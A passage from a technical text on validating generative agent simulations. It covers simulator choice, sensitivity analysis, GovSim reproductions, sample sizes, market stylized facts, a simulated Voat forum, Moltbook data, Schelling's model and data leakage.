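| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under every simulator, but its skill at doing the tasks did not make it good at simulating them. When it was the simulator, its errors led one agent to fail three tasks that the same agent passed under Gemini. In an emergency department task, GPT-5.2 invented rooms, and the agent moved a patient into one of them instead of the room that another patient had just left, as the scoring required. In another task, it left the only suitable database specialist off a roster, so the agent gave an urgent ticket to a manager. In the third, it added a date check that compared a delivery in 2023 with a current date in 2026 and blocked a product return.

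The order of the agents was more stable across simulators than their scores were. The Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked 24 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight agents in the same order. Even the GPT-5.2 simulator, by the published scores, matched Gemini on 21 pairs.

*OccuBench* attributes the four disagreements between Gemini and Qwen to mid-ranked agents with similar scores. This doesn't explain all four, because Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points under Gemini and lost to it by 2 under Qwen. The comparison also favours Gemini, because developers had used it to generate the tasks and confirm that they were solvable. The paper concludes that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, but two simulators could agree on a ranking that would not hold in a real emergency department.

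In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) varied seven settings of a simulated social network at once, which allows them to look for interactions. They ran the simulation 595 times with random combinations of the settings, which included the number of agents, the base model and the pattern of who follows whom. Each run had 2,500 steps, and the agents answered opinion surveys every 250 steps. For each setting, the researchers calculated the share of variance it explained by itself, which estimates a first-order Sobol index when the settings are independent.

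| Outcome | Setting that explained most | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Change in consensus between surveys | Base model, 9.0% | Whether agents saw their own survey answers, 2.8% |
| How easily a classifier spotted AI text | Base model, 26.6% | Whether agents saw their own survey answers, 26.4% |
| How often agents changed their opinion | Number of agents, 23.0% | Base model, 20.0% |
| Change in how far agents were linked to like-minded ones | Whether they started near like-minded agents, 8.8% | Number of agents, 3.7% |

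Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues call the base model the most important choice. That ranking is fair, but the base model explains only 9% of the variance in consensus, and chance and interactions account for much of the rest. They also suspect that the large effect of the number of agents on opinion changes is an artefact of how they ran the surveys.

The effect of letting agents see their own survey answers depended on the model. With Qwen, consensus fell by 0.107 on average when agents could not see their answers, and by only 0.004 when they could. With Minitaur, it fell by 0.095 either way. Testing this setting with only one model would not have revealed the difference. By contrast, placing like-minded agents near each other had an effect in the same direction with every model and population size.

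Adding a biased news account had no measurable effect, even though it held the best-connected position in the network. One account may have been too weak a signal in a network of up to 4,096 agents. There were also no human data to compare the surveys with, so Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues do not claim that any setting is more realistic than another. Each run took between 2 and 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A full Sobol analysis of 12,000 runs would take at least 24,000 processor hours, which helps explain why such analyses are rare for simulations of this kind.

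### Repeating and rewording GovSim

GovSim is one of the few generative simulations that independent researchers have rerun and extended. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced it to study whether language models can share a limited resource. In its best-known version, five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 months. Each month they privately choose how much to catch and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tons, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. When the lake is full, each agent can take 10 tons a month without depleting it, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100.

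Piatti and colleagues found that only the most powerful models fished sustainably. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with eight of the original models, running each three times. Each model passed or failed as it had before. The fishery lasted all 12 months with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and collapsed within two months with the other six. This is good evidence that the original result wasn't due to chance.

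But the result depended heavily on how the task was described. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a mathematically equivalent version of the fishery in which housemates must remove accumulating rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. They tried it on eight models that had failed at fishing, and five lasted 12 months in every run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up the human habit of sharing chores. So it would be too broad to claim that small models can't cooperate, since the evidence came from particular scenarios about a resource.

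A single sentence can change a result as much. When Curvo and colleagues told agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one. The sentence also saved the agents a useful calculation, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean they became more cooperative. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim so that agents can write laws and expel members, and finds that their readiness to sacrifice one another depends on scarcity and on one sentence of framing.

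Translating the instructions into Japanese, by contrast, changed survival very little. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12, and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one month. But DeepSeek-V3's total catch per agent fell from 119 tons to 86 even though its survival time stayed the same, so a conclusion about efficiency would have been less stable than one about survival.

### How many runs a claim needs

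Two runs with identical settings can end differently, because language models choose their words partly at random and many simulations also include random events. Curvo and colleagues tested a team of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents three times. The team collapsed after three months in one run and four in another, but survived all 12 in the third. The average of 6.3 months doesn't describe any of these runs, so when outcomes split like this, researchers should also report the share of runs that ended each way.

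Three runs can support only weak claims about how often a team survives. If a team's true survival rate is p, the chance that it survives all n runs is pⁿ. A team with a true rate of 37% would survive three out of three about 5% of the time, so a perfect record over three runs rules out only rates below about 37% at 95% confidence. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses five GovSim runs per condition, and a perfect record over five would rule out only rates below about 55%. To show with the same confidence that a team survives at least 95% of the time, researchers would need 59 runs without a collapse.

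Comparing two averages requires a different calculation. Suppose results vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. They need roughly

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

runs for each condition. The results of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues show how quickly this grows. Average changes in consensus differed by 0.120 between Minitaur and Gemma, and about 15 runs per model would be enough to detect a difference of that size. Minitaur and Qwen differed by only 0.040, which would take about 190. These figures are somewhat high for a simulation with fixed settings, because the standard deviations also include the effects of the settings that varied at random.

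The sample size is the number of runs, even when each run contains thousands of agents. Agents in one run influence one another, so 4,096 agents who reach a consensus provide one observation of consensus. Zheng and colleagues treat a whole group as one experimental unit. They also give both sides of a comparison the same agents and the same starting environment, which removes some chance differences between the two sides, though the language model's random choices still differ.

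Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a very precise estimate of its average result, but another reasonable wording may have a different average. Suppose averages vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and runs of the same prompt also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers use thirty runs of one prompt to estimate the average over all reasonable prompts, the standard error is √(10² + 10²/30), or about 10.2 points. If they divide the thirty runs equally among ten prompts, it falls to √(10²/10 + 10²/30), or about 3.7 points. The same reasoning applies to base models.

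How many variations researchers should test depends on what they want to conclude. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that even a study meant only to suggest hypotheses should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. For a claim about why something happens, they also want tests that vary memory, interaction rules, the environment and how outcomes are measured. They set the highest standard for policy advice.

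### Stable results that are wrong

A sensitivity analysis covers only the possibilities the analyst chose to include. Even the Sobol indices depend on the chosen ranges. In the earlier example, narrowing the range of X2 from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] reduces its total index from 0.75 to about 0.43, although the formula for Y is the same. An analyst who is too confident about an input, and so gives it too narrow a range, will make it look less important than it is.

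The phone charger shop shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose the designers are fairly sure that e is about 1.5, and test values from 1.4 to 1.6. The best simulated price falls from $35 to about $27 as e rises. Every run supports raising the price from $20, so the advice looks robust. But if e is really 3, the best price is $15.

Errors in a model's structure are harder to find, because changing the existing parameters may not correct them. In the CovidSim study, the researchers compared their predictions with the deaths Britain recorded. Neither scenario's range of predictions captured the data well, even after allowing for uncertainty in all 19 inputs. In both scenarios, infections rose too slowly at the start, probably because the epidemic had begun earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The researchers then tried fitting the intensive-care thresholds for starting and stopping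 restrictions to the data, but this wasn't enough to fix the mismatch. The Imperial team had not claimed that its settings would match deaths in the following months. Its main message was that several measures would be needed together, and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

Swapping the language model that plays the customers can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every available model played customers who were more patient than real ones, an AI agent that keeps callers waiting would score well in every run. Comparing the simulated calls with records of when real callers hang up would reveal the error.

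## Comparing emergent behaviour with documented regularities

A simulated market or forum produces patterns that nobody wrote into its rules, and researchers have often documented the same kinds of pattern in real data. A validator can compare the two without running an experiment on the target system. Among the studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, a loose comparison with well-known social patterns was the most common kind of validation. The value of a comparison depends on how strictly the validator carries it out.

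### How to run the comparison

The validator starts by choosing regularities that matter for the intended use. Before any run, they write down how to calculate each one and how close the simulated value must be to the real one. The designers then calibrate the simulated world on other data. If the designers adjust a parameter until simulated sales peak at weekends, as real sales do, the validator can no longer use the weekend peak to test the simulation, because the designers built it in.

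Next, the validator runs the world many times with different random seeds and applies the same calculation to the simulated and real data, sampled at the same intervals. For example, if the real prices are daily closing prices, the validator should take one simulated price per day, because prices behave differently from minute to minute than from day to day.

Averages alone can hide large errors. Suppose a simulated phone charger shop sells between 38 and 42 chargers every day, while the real shop sells 10 on half its days and 70 on the other half. Both average 40, but a warehouse staffed for the simulated shop would have too few workers on half the days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is one measure that detects the difference. For every possible sales figure, the validator compares the share of simulated days at or below it with the share of real days at or below it, and the distance is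 the largest gap. No simulated day has sales of 37 or fewer, but half the real days do, so the distance here is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real data vary too, so it helps to have data from several separate periods. If two real months typically differ by 100 sales, a simulated month that is 50 sales away from the real average is unremarkable.

### Three regularities of market prices

Financial markets best illustrate the method in detail because researchers have studied their regularities for decades. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) collects regularities common to a wide variety of markets and financial instruments. *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2025) counts 11 of them and notes that modellers treat them as constraints that a realistic model should satisfy.

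Most of them concern returns. The return r_t is the change in price over one period, usually calculated as ln(P_t / P_{t−1}), which for small changes is almost the same as the percentage change. Three regularities come up in nearly every test:

- **Heavy tails.** Very large returns are more common than a normal distribution allows. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, K = mean[(r − r̄)⁴] / (mean[(r − r̄)²])² − 3, where r̄ is the average return. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for heavy tails.
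- **Almost no autocorrelation of returns.** Today's return is of little use for predicting tomorrow's with a straight line. The autocorrelation at lag τ is ρ(τ) = Σ(r_t − r̄)(r_{t+τ} − r̄) / Σ(r_t − r̄)². According to Cont, it is often insignificant except over very short intervals within a day, of about 20 minutes.
- **Slowly decaying autocorrelation of absolute returns.** The calculation is the same, but with |r| in place of r, which ignores the direction of each move. The result is positive and shrinks slowly as the lag grows, because large moves tend to follow large moves. For daily stock returns it usually starts between 0.2 and 0.3.

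A simulated price can pass one of these tests and fail another. Consider two invented series of 20 daily returns, in per cent:

- Series A: +1, +1, −1, +6, +1, +1, −1, −6, +1, +1, −1, +6, +1, −1, −1, −6, +1, −1, −1, −1
- Series B: +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +6, +6, −6, +1, −6, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1

Both series contain the same 20 returns in a different order. The average return is 0, the average square is 8 and the average fourth power is 260, so the excess kurtosis K is 260/64 − 3, or about 1.1, for both. In each series, the products of neighbouring returns add up to 1 and the squares add up to 160, so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is 1/160, or about 0.006.

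The absolute returns average 2 in both series, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 80. But the products of neighbouring deviations add up to −21 in series A and 29 in series B.

| Statistic | Series A | Series B | Typical of real markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.1 | 1.1 | Positive |
| Autocorrelation of returns, lag 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Near 0 |
| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, lag 1 | −0.26 | 0.36 | Positive |

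Series A has heavy tails and its moves are unpredictable in direction, but its large moves are spread out evenly. An AI system that manages risk in such a market could learn that the day after a crash is always calm, when in real markets it is usually turbulent.

Twenty returns are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test. With n unrelated returns, chance often produces autocorrelations as large as 2/√n, which is 0.45 when n is 20. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which describes a market simulator, requires an autocorrelation above 0.1 at each lag from 1 to 5 to pass its test for volatility clustering. A validator needs about 400 returns to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.1 from chance.

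The same checklist includes a test for whether extreme returns arrive in bursts. The test uses the Fano factor, which is the variance of the number of extreme returns in successive time windows divided by the average number. A value above 1 means that extreme returns cluster. With five-day windows, the counts of 6% moves are 1, 1, 1, 1 in series A and 0, 4, 0, 0 in series B, so the Fano factors are 0 and 3.

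### Market simulators under test

*KineticSim* (2026) describes a fast market simulator whose traders follow simple rules. In its standard configuration, 15% are market makers, who offer to buy and sell, and 15% are momentum traders, who follow recent price movements. The rest trade at random. The simulated returns had heavy tails and clustered volatility. However, the autocorrelation of returns at lag 1 was −0.34, so a rise in one step tended to precede a fall in the next.

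The paper attributes this to "bid–ask bounce". Market makers sell at a slightly higher price than they buy, and the recorded price jumps between the two as customers buy and sell. Real prices do this over very short intervals, so the result is acceptable if one simulated step represents a few seconds. If a step represents a day, the result contradicts one of the best-established regularities in finance. A correlation of −0.34 would let a trader predict about 12% of the variance of the next return. Whether an AI trader could profit from this prediction in the simulator depends on whether it has to pay the gap between the two prices.

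*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a clearer failure. TwinMarket, an earlier simulator, had reproduced heavy tails and volatility clustering with investors played by GPT-4o. The researchers tried to get the same result with a much simpler trader. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek for trading decisions, given the recent price trend, what other traders were doing, and the trader's own profit or loss. They then fitted a trader with only a few parameters to the answers. Like the language models, this trader followed trends, copied its peers and tended to sell when in profit.

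When the researchers put many of these traders into a basic market, the heavy tails did not appear. Excess kurtosis was about 0 at a moderate level of coupling, meaning how strongly the traders' behaviour feeds back through the market. When the researchers raised the coupling, the same traders produced an excess kurtosis above 7. Heavy tails in this market therefore depended on the coupling as well as on the traders, so matching individual decisions was not enough to produce them.

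This also shows how a validation test can turn into calibration. A designer who raises the coupling until the heavy tails look right has fitted the simulator to them and needs another regularity to validate it. It would be better to estimate the coupling separately, for example from records of how far real prices move after orders of a given size.

Another useful check is whether a much cruder simulation would pass the same test. Ishbulatov's *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes comparing elaborate simulated traders with "zero-intelligence" ones, which have no memory and no strategy. Gode and Sunder found in 1993 that such traders, limited only by a budget, made an auction about as efficient as experienced human traders did. An efficient simulated market is therefore poor evidence that its traders are realistic. Ishbulatov reports that zero-intelligence models fail to reproduce heavy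 tails and volatility clustering, which makes these regularities better tests, though he has not yet built the simulator he proposes. These tests are still fairly easy to pass, since KineticSim produced both regularities with a population that mostly traded at random.

### Using several weak patterns together

In 2005, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described pattern-oriented modelling in the journal *Science*. A modeller collects several patterns at different scales, such as the behaviour of individuals, the structure of groups and changes in the whole population over time. The modeller then tests rival models against every pattern and rejects those that fail, because many models can reproduce any one pattern but far fewer can reproduce them all.

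One of their examples is a model of natural beech forests. These forests form a mosaic of patches at different stages of growth, which a model can reproduce without representing the height of trees. To reproduce the forest's vertical layers as well, the modellers had to include height. The resulting model also predicted features they had not used to build it, such as the locations of very old trees, and these predictions agreed well with observations.

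The phone charger shop, whose sales stay high for a month after a discount ends, can illustrate how the rejection works. Returning buyers and word of mouth could both explain this, and so could a rival shop that has run out of stock. The designers turn each explanation into a version of the simulated shop:

| Pattern in the month after the discount | Buyers return | Buyers tell neighbours | Rival out of stock | Real shop |
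|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most orders come from new customers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New customers live near earlier ones | No | Yes | No | Yes |

High sales can't distinguish between the three versions. Each of the other two patterns could also have another cause, because new customers could come from many sources and neighbours often have similar incomes. Together, however, the patterns rule out all but one version. That version may still be wrong, since a mechanism nobody thought of could produce all three patterns.

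Matching several patterns is stronger evidence for a model when the patterns are less closely related. A wrong model with a 50% chance of matching each of five patterns has about a 3% chance of matching all five if they are independent, but still a 50% chance if they are one pattern measured in five ways. Volatility clustering and bursts of extreme returns, for example, are closely related. Series A failed both tests and series B had the right sign on both, so passing the second test adds less evidence than it seems to.

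A pattern is a more useful test when some rival models reproduce it and others don't. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one such pattern. In real markets, returns tend to be lower after a price nears its all-time high. Simulated markets with only traditional rule-based traders did not reproduce this, but markets that also included investors played by language models did, while still reproducing the standard regularities. This is evidence against the rule-based traders tested, but a new rule-based trader that takes the all-time high into account might also reproduce the pattern.

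### A simulated technology forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough comparisons between a generative simulation and a real online community. The researchers, from the University of Belgrade and other Serbian institutes, simulated the technology forum of Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared these runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

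They used ten other periods of Voat data to set the size and turnover of the population and the likelihood of posting and replying. Each agent had an age, an education level, a political leaning, some interests and a tendency towards toxic language. Agents could share links from a list of 1,000 that Voat users had posted. The language model was Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because models with the usual safety training tend to be too polite and agreeable for a quarrelsome forum. The agents had no memory of their own. When one opened a thread, it saw at most three earlier items.

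The comparison covered five dimensions: activity, the network of who replies to whom, toxicity, topics, and whether people in a conversation start to write alike. These are some of the results for the first three:

| Measure, per 30 days | Simulation | Voat | Do the 99% confidence intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Users active on an average day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
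| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Average thread size | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Mean toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
| Share of that group in the core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

The matches on users, posts and daily activity are the least informative results, because the researchers had calibrated the simulation to similar quantities. They calibrated it on different months of data from those used in the comparison, so the matches do show that the settings carry over to other periods of the same forum. The simulation did not match the forum on comments, even though comments were part of the calibration, because one reply can set off others in ways that are hard to predict from the settings.

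Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard. The interval for the real number of opening posts runs from 495 to 642, so quite different simulations would have passed. Fewer months of real data would have widened the interval and made passing even easier. Tomašević and colleagues accordingly describe the overlaps as coarse agreement. A stricter validator could decide in advance that the simulated average must be within, say, 10% of the real one, and collect enough data to check.

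The real forum also varied much more than the simulation, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of the number of opening posts was 146 between real periods and 32 between simulated runs, and for the number of users it was 170 and 30. This is partly because all the runs had the same settings, while the real forum changed over several years. A developer who tested a moderation system in this simulation would learn little about how it performs in an unusually busy month.

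The clearest structural difference was in the core, a small set of users with many connections to each other and to everyone else. Relative to the connected group, the simulated core was almost four times as large as the real one, and its members had weaker ties to users outside it. The published interval suggests that the gap in core size was more than seven times the standard deviation between real periods. Opening posts were also far more concentrated on Voat, where the most active 1% of users wrote 30.4% of them in a typical period, against 5.1% in the simulation. On Voat, 8.7% of connected pairs interacted more than once, against 5.9% in the simulation.

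The researchers suggest several causes. Each agent could take at most ten actions in a round, so none could dominate the forum as real enthusiasts do. The rules that decided which posts agents saw were simpler than on a real site. And agents without memories can't recognise someone they argued with yesterday, so lasting relationships are unlikely to form.

Mean toxicity was 20% higher in the simulation than on Voat. Simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, but simulated comments were somewhat less toxic than real comments. A filter for opening posts would therefore encounter far more abuse in the simulation than it would on Voat, and a filter for replies would encounter less. In separate ten-day runs, replacing the agents' personas with neutral ones cut mean toxicity by 47%. The researchers think they can fix the mismatch by tuning, but if they tune to the same 30 periods,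 they will need new data to validate the result.

Of the simulated topics, 99.6% resembled at least one Voat topic, but this measure doesn't show how many of Voat's topics the simulation covered. Each run produced about 24 topics, while a sample of Voat threads produced 140. A simulated forum that discussed only Linux would score 100%. The agents also received interests and links chosen to suit the forum, so some of the agreement came from the setup. The researchers point out that the matching topics closely follow the list of interests.

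The last dimension, similarity of writing style, had no Voat figure for comparison. The benchmark came from an earlier study of GPT-4o mini. Simulated users wrote more alike when their messages were close together in a thread, but the effect faded over three turns and then levelled off. The agents could see only three earlier items, so the pattern probably reflects this software limit rather than social behaviour.

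### Elections, storms and politicians on X

*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with three real events and, in each case, tested whether breaking one part of the simulation made the fit worse. This shows which parts the simulation's accuracy depends on.

Researchers simulated the 2026 Scottish Parliament election with 60 voting agents in each of 73 constituencies, using profiles based on census records. For comparison, they also ran the simulation with the same profiles shuffled between constituencies. They measured the error as the percentage of votes that would have to change party for the simulated result to match the actual one. The average error was 9.05 percentage points with the profiles in the right places and 16.90 with them shuffled. The election took place after the language models' published knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the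 result in training. An error of nine points is still large enough to get the winner wrong in many close contests, and the study doesn't compare it with a simple forecast such as the previous election's result.

Their simulation of traffic during a storm in Finland gained less from realistic detail. Giving agents the local roads and weather, rather than an average for all 24 sites, reduced the error in traffic flow from 37 to 33 percentage points. The improvement in predicted speeds was small enough to be due to chance. In their simulation of how news about the Higgs boson spread, using the real network of connections instead of a random one with the same numbers of agents and links reduced their combined measure of error by 28%. This comparison comes closest of the three to testing emergent behaviour, because the spread of news depends on agents passing it to one another.

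The result of a comparison in one setting may not hold in another. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) had a small language model imitate politicians on X and the people who replied to them, in English and German. They compared a model that only received examples in its prompt with one trained further on real posts. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts and equals 1 when they are identical. The further training raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones.

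In English posts, training raised the correlation between real and imitated messages from 0.44 to 0.62 for sentiment but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.20 for hateful language. These tests compare single messages, so they would not show whether a whole simulated network behaves realistically. They also cover only the most active users. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the agents and report it alongside their findings.

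### Who chooses the regularities

Designers usually decide which regularities to test, and they have some freedom even in finance. The lists of regularities collected on the web page *Stylized Facts* differ considerably. One from 2001 covers the clustering of volatility and trading volume and the distributions of returns and trading volume. Another from the same year includes seasonal patterns, which are missing from Cont's list of 11. A designer whose simulator doesn't produce seasonal patterns can therefore choose a respectable list that omits them.

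Real data may not show every regularity on a list either. In an early version of their study, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tested Cont's 11 regularities on the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using intraday prices from October 2018 to March 2019. They found evidence for eight. A simulator that reproduced all 11 would be less like those stocks than one that reproduced only those eight. Validators should calculate each statistic from their own target system's data instead of assuming that a textbook regularity holds.

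The best protection against convenient choices is to select regularities that matter for the simulation's intended use. For an AI system that sells large blocks of shares, it matters how far each sale pushes down the price and how quickly the price recovers, while a good match on daily kurtosis is almost irrelevant. Someone other than the designer could choose the regularities, or the designer could publish the list before running the simulation. Reports should then cover every item on the list, including the failures. Regularities also describe how a system behaves when nobody interferes with it, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of interference, which worlds such as MiniCorp are meant to predict.

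### Societies made up of AI agents

Sometimes there is no documented regularity to compare with. The simulated town Emergence World, for example, represents fleets of interacting AI agents, which researchers have had little time to study. Regularities from human societies are a poor substitute, because there is no reason why a realistic simulation of AI agents should resemble a human society.

Some real data now exist from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum designed for AI agents that attracted many researchers in early 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Some broad patterns were familiar from human networks. A few agents were far more active than the rest, and any two agents were connected by a chain of about three links on average.

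Conversations on Moltbook were much less like those on human forums. Posts received about eight comments on average, but 93.5% of comments had no replies. More than a third of messages were exact copies of templates that had spread through the network. Only about a fifth of connections were mutual. A simulated forum for AI agents that produced long, human-looking discussions would look more believable than Moltbook but be less accurate.

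*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of connections on Moltbook grows with the number of users much as it does in human networks, but that the network has extreme values on several other measures. A validator who checked only the growth in connections could not tell a society of AI agents from a human one. However, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that many human social media networks also have few two-way connections, so low reciprocity alone doesn't distinguish AI agents from humans.

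These figures are still a weak standard for validation. *Let There Be Claws* cites reports that Moltbook did little or nothing to verify whether an AI agent or a person ran each account, so some of the data may come from people. Data from a few days on one new website also can't show that a pattern recurs. The copied templates, for example, may have been a first-week fad. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired the site, so it may also have changed since. Because developers replace their language models every few months, patterns among AI agents may not last as long as patterns among people.

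Moltbook's agents also do different work from a company's customer-service agents, which pass on cases and share access to accounts rather than write posts for one another. The company's own logs would be better evidence for a simulation of its agents. A validator could measure how often agents hand over a case, how often two of them work on the same case by mistake, and how long it takes for another agent to correct an error. The designers could calibrate the simulation on one month's logs, and the validator could test it on later months, including some after the company has switched to a new language model. Until such logs exist, developers can test whether their conclusion holds both when simulated agents mostly ignore each other, as on Moltbook, and when they respond as often as people do.

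## How much a matching pattern proves

A simulated world can reproduce a real pattern for the wrong reason. A match therefore proves less the more likely a wrong simulation is to produce it, and that likelihood is often high.

### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example around 1970. *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015) describes the usual version of his model, in which agents of two colours live on a grid and move if too few of their eight nearest neighbours share their colour. Suppose each agent wants at least 30% of its neighbours to share its colour. An agent with three like-coloured neighbours out of eight (37.5%) stays. If one of the three leaves, the share falls below 30%, whether the square stays empty or an agent of the other colour takes it. The agent then moves too, which lowers the share for the like-coloured neighbours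 it leaves behind.

Moves can spread this way until the grid splits into large single-colour areas that nobody wanted. *Emergence* (2025) notes that a 30% preference is enough to produce segregation, and that racist agents who want only neighbours like themselves also produce it. The pattern alone therefore doesn't imply racism, and it doesn't imply Schelling's mechanism either. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) lists what his model leaves out, including institutional causes and differences in income. Landlords who refuse some tenants could segregate a city whose residents had no preferences.

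The argument from underdetermination runs as follows:

1. A simulation in which people have mild preferences produces segregation.
2. Real cities are segregated.
3. Other mechanisms, such as discrimination by landlords, also produce segregation.
4. A match favours one mechanism over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.
5. So if mild preferences and discrimination make segregation about equally likely, the match gives no reason to prefer either.

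To reject the conclusion, a critic has to dispute the third or fifth step, usually by finding a more detailed pattern. In *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (2010), agents who are happiest in evenly mixed neighbourhoods settle into something like a tiling across the city, which a map could distinguish from a division into large blocks. More detail doesn't always help, though. When *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) replaced random moves with deliberate choices of location, the outcomes looked very similar to Schelling's.

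The choice between mechanisms matters when someone wants to intervene. A law against discrimination by landlords could transform one of these simulated cities and leave another unchanged. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) treats every mechanism that generates a pattern as a candidate explanation and uses evidence about individuals to choose between them. For segregation, that could mean asking households why they moved.

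### Putting a number on a match

Bayes' rule turns the fourth step of the argument into arithmetic. Let p be the initial confidence that the simulation has the right mechanism. Let a be the probability of a match if it does, and b the probability of a match if a rival mechanism is the real one. After a match, confidence becomes

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The table starts from even odds, so p is 0.5.

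| Patterns matched | a, for each pattern | b, for each pattern | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| One | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Three, independent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Three, independent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 96% |

Reaching 96% would take 28 independent patterns of the weaker kind. This is why pattern-oriented modellers look for patterns that rival models fail to reproduce.

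Two patterns are independent if learning that the first matched doesn't change the chance that the second does, both when the simulation's mechanism is the real one and when the rival mechanism is. A phone charger shop's monthly orders and the parcels it packs aren't independent, because nearly every order becomes a parcel. If three patterns each have a 0.9 chance of matching under the simulation's mechanism and 0.3 under the rival, but always match or fail together, confidence stops at 75%, the same as after one match.

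A failure to match can greatly reduce confidence. With the same probabilities, two matches and one failure leave confidence at 56%, but reporting only the two matches would make it appear to be 90%.

The 96% also assumes that there are only two candidate mechanisms. If a third was equally likely at the start and produces each pattern with probability 0.9, the probability of the simulation's own mechanism after three matches is only 49%. Validators can't calculate the effect of a mechanism nobody has thought of, so these percentages are best read as upper limits. When they know of a rival mechanism, they can estimate b by building that mechanism into the simulation and counting the runs that match.

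### Patterns the designers built in

If designers used a pattern for calibration, b is close to 1, because they could have fitted a wrong mechanism to it too. A held-out pattern is a better test, but only if it doesn't follow from the fitted one and designers don't repeatedly adjust the simulation and check it against the same held-out pattern. Suppose a useless adjustment has a 10% chance of passing the held-out test. If designers try ten such adjustments, and each passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

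Designers can also build a pattern into the agents' instructions, as Emergence World's designers partly did with violence. Holding back data won't expose this, because simulated customers who are told to be loyal will be loyal in every month, including the months held back.

### Findings the language model has already read

A language model's training data may include the published result that a simulation is supposed to reproduce, a problem researchers call data leakage. The most detailed dispute about this concerns the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs, each picks a name, and both score if the names match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that populations of language models settled on shared names without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that this behaviour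 was indistinguishable from recall of training text. When they asked a language model about the game's instructions, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted rapid convergence.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, gave several reasons to doubt this explanation:

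- All the models they questioned answered that they were playing one opponent, whereas published naming games mostly involve populations. If every agent kept the first name that worked, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree.
- Small groups of agents committed to another name overturned an established one. Agents that simply repeated what had worked would have resisted.
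- Some populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned a shared name for a stronger one with no committed agents present. Not every model did this.

These are good reasons to think the models weren't repeating a memorised story about populations, but they don't show that the simulated process resembles the human one. The spontaneous switch even counts against using Llama as a stand-in for people, because it seems to come from a bias peculiar to that model.

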